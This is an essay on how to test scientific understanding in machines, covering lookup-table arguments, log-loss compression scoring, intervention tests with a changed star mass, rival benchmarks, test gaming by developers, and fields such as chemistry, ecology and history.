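1. A judge can learn about all possible conversations from a random sample. Suppose a machine replies sensibly in more than 75% of the conversations sampled. If it could really handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance of this happening would be about 1 in 500 with 100 conversations, and 1 in 10^27 with 1,000.
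2. A table that covers half of all possible conversations has to grow exponentially with their length. English carries about one bit per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the table.
3. The universe can't hold a table beyond a certain size. Shieber puts its capacity at no more than 10^200 bits, which such a table would exceed once conversations passed about 670 characters. That is 140 words, or less than a minute of talking.

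The result barely depends on the physics, since the limit would still be only about 4,000 characters if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits. Shieber later also accounted for communication time, and concluded in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that a memorizing machine could pass a test lasting only a few seconds.

Shieber concedes that this isn't a logical proof, because it needs an assumption about physics and leaves a tiny chance of error. The argument also answers only Block's objection, and there may be other reasons to deny that passing the test shows intelligence. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) adds that the table in the objection must cover every case, not rely on vaguely imagined tricks. Shieber's argument doesn't rule out a machine that combines a smaller table with clever shortcuts.

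The same reasoning works for a science exam. Suppose each question gives five quantities, such as a star's mass and a planet's distance, speed, direction and date, and each quantity has 1,000 possible values. That makes 10^15 questions. At 10 bits per answer, a full table would take 1,250 terabytes, and a 14-gigabyte model has room for about one answer in 90,000. A model that gets most of 100 random questions right therefore isn't looking up the answers in a full table. But a table with only ten values for each quantity would fit into 125 kilobytes, and a system could estimate the answers in between by interpolation. The examiner would therefore have to ask about cases outside the table's range, such as a star heavier than any in it.

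An examiner can rule out pure storage without measuring the length of any model, as long as there are far too many possible questions to store. Scoring the answers in bits can also separate systems that get the same number right. Suppose two systems each answer ten yes-or-no questions and get six right. One gave each of its answers a probability of 60%, and the other 99%. The first has a log loss of 9.7 bits and the second 26.7, while giving every answer a probability of 50% would result in a log loss of 10 bits.

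### Rules that can reverse the result

An examiner who scores systems in bits must first settle several rules, any of which can change which system wins. The table shows invented results, in bits per position, for two systems that predict positions of Mars. Listing a position takes 10 bits, 4 of which are unpredictable measurement error. System B does better only under the basic rules.

| Rule | A | B |
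|---|---|---|
| Basic test: new records, positions only, no tools, up to a minute each | 8 | 5 |
| The printed layout counts too | 9 | 11 |
| Tools are allowed | 4.5 | 5 |
| Each prediction must take under a second | 8 | 9 |
| The records were in A's training data | 1 | 5 |
| The size of each system counts | 9 | 15 |
| B's reference book counts | 8 | 10 |

**Data about the domain.** When two systems compress an observatory's table of planetary positions, system A may do better than system B because it has learned the table's layout, even if B knows more astronomy. The examiner can avoid this by giving both systems the layout and scoring only the positions. For text, the examiner can supply a sentence about a chemical and score only the boiling point at the end. Repeating the test with different units and column order also helps, because a system that knows how planets move should still predict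 their positions well.

**Weights.** In the table, A's weights take up 10,000 bits and B's take up 100,000. Spread over 10,000 positions, they add 1 bit per position for A and 10 for B. Over a million positions they would add almost nothing, and B would again score better. Most compression scores that researchers now use leave out the weights. That seems reasonable in a test of understanding if there are too many possible questions for the weights to store the answers.

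**Tools and documents.** Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained system on its own from one with access to tools, and both from a larger unit that may include a person. They note that some products marketed as one model pass questions to several models. An examiner who doesn't specify which of these is being tested may credit a model with the knowledge in its tools. Shieber repeats Block's story about a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly but may know almost nothing about chess. A system with internet access can similarly copy answers from an astronomy website, so the examiner should record every call to a tool and also run the test without tools.

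**Shared background and language.** B's reference book takes 50,000 bits, which would add 5 bits per position if it counted. If the examiner wants to know whether a system can use established astronomy, both systems should have the book without its bits being counted. If the question is whether a system could have found the laws, neither should have it. If the systems have to state a law, the examiner also needs to specify a language, since Kepler's third law took 25 bits in one of the small languages described earlier and 80 in the other. The examiner can guard against this difference by choosing two or three reasonable languages before the test and accepting a ranking only if it is the same in all of them.

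**Computing time.** B is accurate because it calculates for up to a minute. *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) describes one way to account for this, a measure of Leonid Levin's that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length in bits. Doubling the time adds one bit, so a million times as much computing adds only about 20 bits. A fixed time limit is simpler, and the examiner can report results for several limits.

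**Data newer than the training.** A's score of 1 bit shows that the test data leaked into its training, because no prediction made without seeing that data can get below the 4 bits of measurement error. In most sciences nobody knows the error that exactly, so the examiner has to use records made after training ended. Even new records don't rule out a leak for the planets, since astronomers publish tables of their positions decades ahead. Newly discovered asteroids would be a better choice.

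### Two systems and a heavier star

All the cases so far come from an undisturbed solar system. To find out whether a system's predictions depend on the right causes, the examiner has to change something. In another invented example, listing a position again takes 10 bits, but better instruments leave only about 2 bits of measurement error. Systems C and D both encode positions on familiar orbits in 2 bits per observation. The examiner then changes the star's mass, tells both systems the new value, and asks them to predict the planet's positions. C now needs 9 bits per observation and D needs 2.5.

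Over 100 observations of familiar orbits, each system uses 200 bits, so no amount of such data would separate them. With the changed star, C uses 900 bits and D uses 250. D therefore gave the observed positions 2^650 times the probability that C did, which can't be luck. This supports the claim that D's predictions hold up when the mass changes, at least for masses like the one tested, and that C's don't. C's predictions had mostly become vague, since a system that remained sure of the old orbit would have used far more than 10 bits per observation.

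It doesn't show that D contains Newton's law. D may have trained on stars of many masses and be interpolating between them. D may even have ignored the mass. If the systems see each position before predicting the next, D could work out the new orbit from the first few. It would still average 2.5 bits if it used 8 for each of the first five positions and 2.2 for each of the others. The examiner should therefore score the earliest predictions separately, before D has seen enough positions to work out the orbit.

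Two controls would help. In one, the examiner changes the mass without telling the systems, and a system that relies on the stated mass should make much worse predictions at first. In the other, the examiner announces a change that doesn't affect the orbit, such as a new name for the star, and the predictions should stay the same. The examiner should also retest C with the mass stated in a different format, in case it failed because it couldn't read the announcement.

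The comparison ranks C and D on one kind of change. It doesn't cover tides or moons, and it sets no score above which a system counts as understanding planets. But it provides the kind of evidence that was missing for the networks trained on simulated orbits, whose low loss couldn't show whether they had learned forces. This kind of evidence also separates cause from effect in the flagpole example.

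Nobody can change the mass of a real star, so the examiner would have to use a simulator or compare planets around different stars. A simulator only works for a domain whose laws people already know, because somebody has to program those laws. A system could also learn features specific to the simulator, such as the size of its time steps, so it would be wise to use two simulators written by different people.

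### Rival tests

The most developed alternative is a set of questions. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, think that understanding is an ability, and that examiners should judge machines as they judge students, by what they can do. They propose three levels of question:

- What-questions ask for facts, such as the charge of the electron.
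- Why-questions ask for explanations. They may ask why something happened, why it happened instead of something else, or why two things are alike, such as why both hedgehogs and bears hibernate.
- What-if questions ask how things would differ under other conditions. Some change a quantity in the model, such as the stiffness of a spring. Others change something outside it, such as what happens if the spring breaks.

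Experts in each field would write the questions, keep the answers off the internet, and give some questions more weight than others. A reviewer objected that the what-if questions alone are enough. Barman and colleagues reply that a system that can answer only the easier kinds of question may still understand something, and that examiners would want to know how much.

The intervention test in the previous example is a set of what-if questions scored in bits. Scoring in bits adds a penalty for overconfidence and works for systems without language, such as a network that outputs only coordinates. Questions can test more. Asking what happens when the spring breaks shows whether a system knows the limits of its model, which a thousand observations of unbroken springs can't show. A system may also predict orbits very well but be unable to say why planets further out move more slowly, which log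 loss on positions would miss.

Another option is to ask experts to judge explanations, as Mario Krenn and colleagues proposed in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022). A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions the two separately. If the referee can't tell the quality of their explanations apart, the teacher counts as understanding the theory. Barman and colleagues point out that a good teacher would fail this test if the student was a slow learner, and that a bad teacher would pass if teacher and student gave equally wrong explanations. The result also depends on the referee. They would instead test the student before and after the lesson, with different questions on the same material, and test the teacher separately.

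Teaching shows whether people can learn what a system understands, which matters if scientists are to rely on it. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that a check on an AI system shouldn't depend entirely on that system, so for now it needs people who understand the science. A network with an accurate but opaque model would do well on compression and badly at teaching. A fluent system with a poor model may do the reverse, because a good explanation can persuade experts, while log loss only scores predictions against what happened. An examiner could combine the two tests by scoring the student's predictions in bits before and after the lesson.

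The third alternative is to look inside the system. Inspection would distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION if the exam covered only times in the table. It might also reveal a shortcut that none of the test cases exposed. Chen and colleagues warn, however, that current methods work only under limited conditions and often rely on correlations. They also imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. Few people would say this person understands the law. A score on new cases reveals that failure, because information that a system doesn't use saves no bits.

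Some philosophers would accept none of these tests. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart (2025) identifies practical understanding with skills that a person has worked to acquire and deserves credit for. A doctor who has learned to spot tumours in X-rays has this kind of understanding, but someone who sees more detail only because of sharper eyesight does not. Stuart holds that no current or near-future algorithm can have such understanding. A high score wouldn't settle the matter, because it measures what a system can do and not whether it deserves credit for learning to do it.

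### Gaming

If a system does well on a test that its developers had never heard of, the result is strong evidence. *The flawed Turing test* argues that people would have good reason to be impressed if a machine built to track rats through a city unexpectedly passed a Turing test. But nearly everyone has heard of the Turing test, so the first machines to pass it will probably be ones built to pass it. Sanghi and Dowe similarly built their program for IQ tests by studying common questions and writing rules for them, and they say that a small change in a question's format can make the program fail.

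Developers can also train a system for a compression test. If they know that the examiner will change the star's mass, they can train it on a million simulated stars. This isn't exactly cheating, as the system may learn some physics that way, but a good score would then be little evidence of how it handles changes the developers hadn't prepared for. The examiner should keep both the data and the type of change secret, and draw the type of change from a long list. The examiner then has to replace the list after the test.

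The examiner can also be tempted to game the test. In the table above, A's developers could claim a win under any of six reasonable-sounding rules. The examiner should therefore publish the rules before anyone sees a result, and report the scores under several of them.

Shieber argues that a conversation in which a machine replies sensibly convinces the judge who chose the questions, but shouldn't convince anyone who only reads the published transcript, because the judge may have kept to topics that the machine handles well. Programmers call this a cooked demo. A company's own figure for bits per observation has the same weakness unless someone else chose the cases. Barman and colleagues want an independent group of experts to run their benchmark, and a compression test needs one at least as much, because a single number is easier to quote and harder to question than a transcript.

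### Fields with few short laws

Planetary motion is unusually well suited to this test. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) compares how nine fields judge understanding, and most of those fields have little that resembles Kepler's laws. Neuroscience has many models but no fundamental theories. Chemists explain solubility and stability with qualitative ideas that tend to lose their meaning when turned into equations. They predict a new molecule's behavior from familiar groups of atoms within it, and switch between theories that contradict one another, depending on the problem.

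De Regt treats the ability to foresee a theory's consequences without exact calculation as a sign of understanding. This criterion works best in fields with mathematical theories, such as physics. For neuroscience, he and his colleagues consider extending it to models and other representations. For biology, they expect to need several criteria, because exact calculation often has little bearing on understanding in fields such as natural history.

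A compression test can cope with some of this because it needs only outcomes that somebody can predict, not a short law. An examiner could ask which of two solvents will give more of a product and score the probability that the system assigns to the right one. The length of the system's theory should count for little or nothing, since a chemist with five overlapping models may well understand more than a chemist with one, even though the five models take longer to describe.

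Knowing what a good score would be is harder. With Mars, astronomers can estimate the measurement error and work out how many bits a perfect predictor would save, but nobody can do that for a pond. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an ecologist wants to predict which of 20 species live in a pond, and each species lives in about a fifth of the region's ponds. A plain list takes 20 bits, and someone who knows only how common the species are needs about 14. If a good local ecologist needs 10 after seeing the pond, and a system given the same information needs 11, the ecologist saves about 4 bits and the system about 3, or three quarters as much. Comparing systems with experts gives the examiner a usable scale, although it would understate a system that knows more than any expert.

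Ecologists can intervene, for example by removing the fish from some ponds and not from others, but such experiments are slow and there will never be many of them. Geologists have a different problem, because they want to explain things that happened once, long ago. De Regt and colleagues describe how geologists study rivers that abandoned one channel for another. In general, the higher a river stands above the surrounding plain, the more likely a flood is to send it down a new course. Geologists also build small deltas from sand and water in the laboratory. An examiner could use these for what-if questions, such as what happens if the sea level rises, and use ancient deposits that nobody has yet described as fresh data.

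De Regt and colleagues add that geologists who study old river deposits and geomorphologists who study how channels divide have different skills, and that neither group can easily follow the other's work. A test of "understanding rivers" would thus have to specify which group's questions it includes.

History is the hardest case because historians can't intervene and events don't repeat. An examiner could measure how well a system predicts letters from a newly opened archive, which no system has trained on. Most of the compression would come from knowing the language and the habits of letter-writers, so the examiner would need a comparison system that had read plenty of letters from the period but nothing about the events. The two systems might differ by a few bits per letter. Such a test could detect that a system knew who was allied with whom, but it would probably be too coarse to tell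 a good historian from an excellent one. A long conversation with another historian is still a better exam for that.
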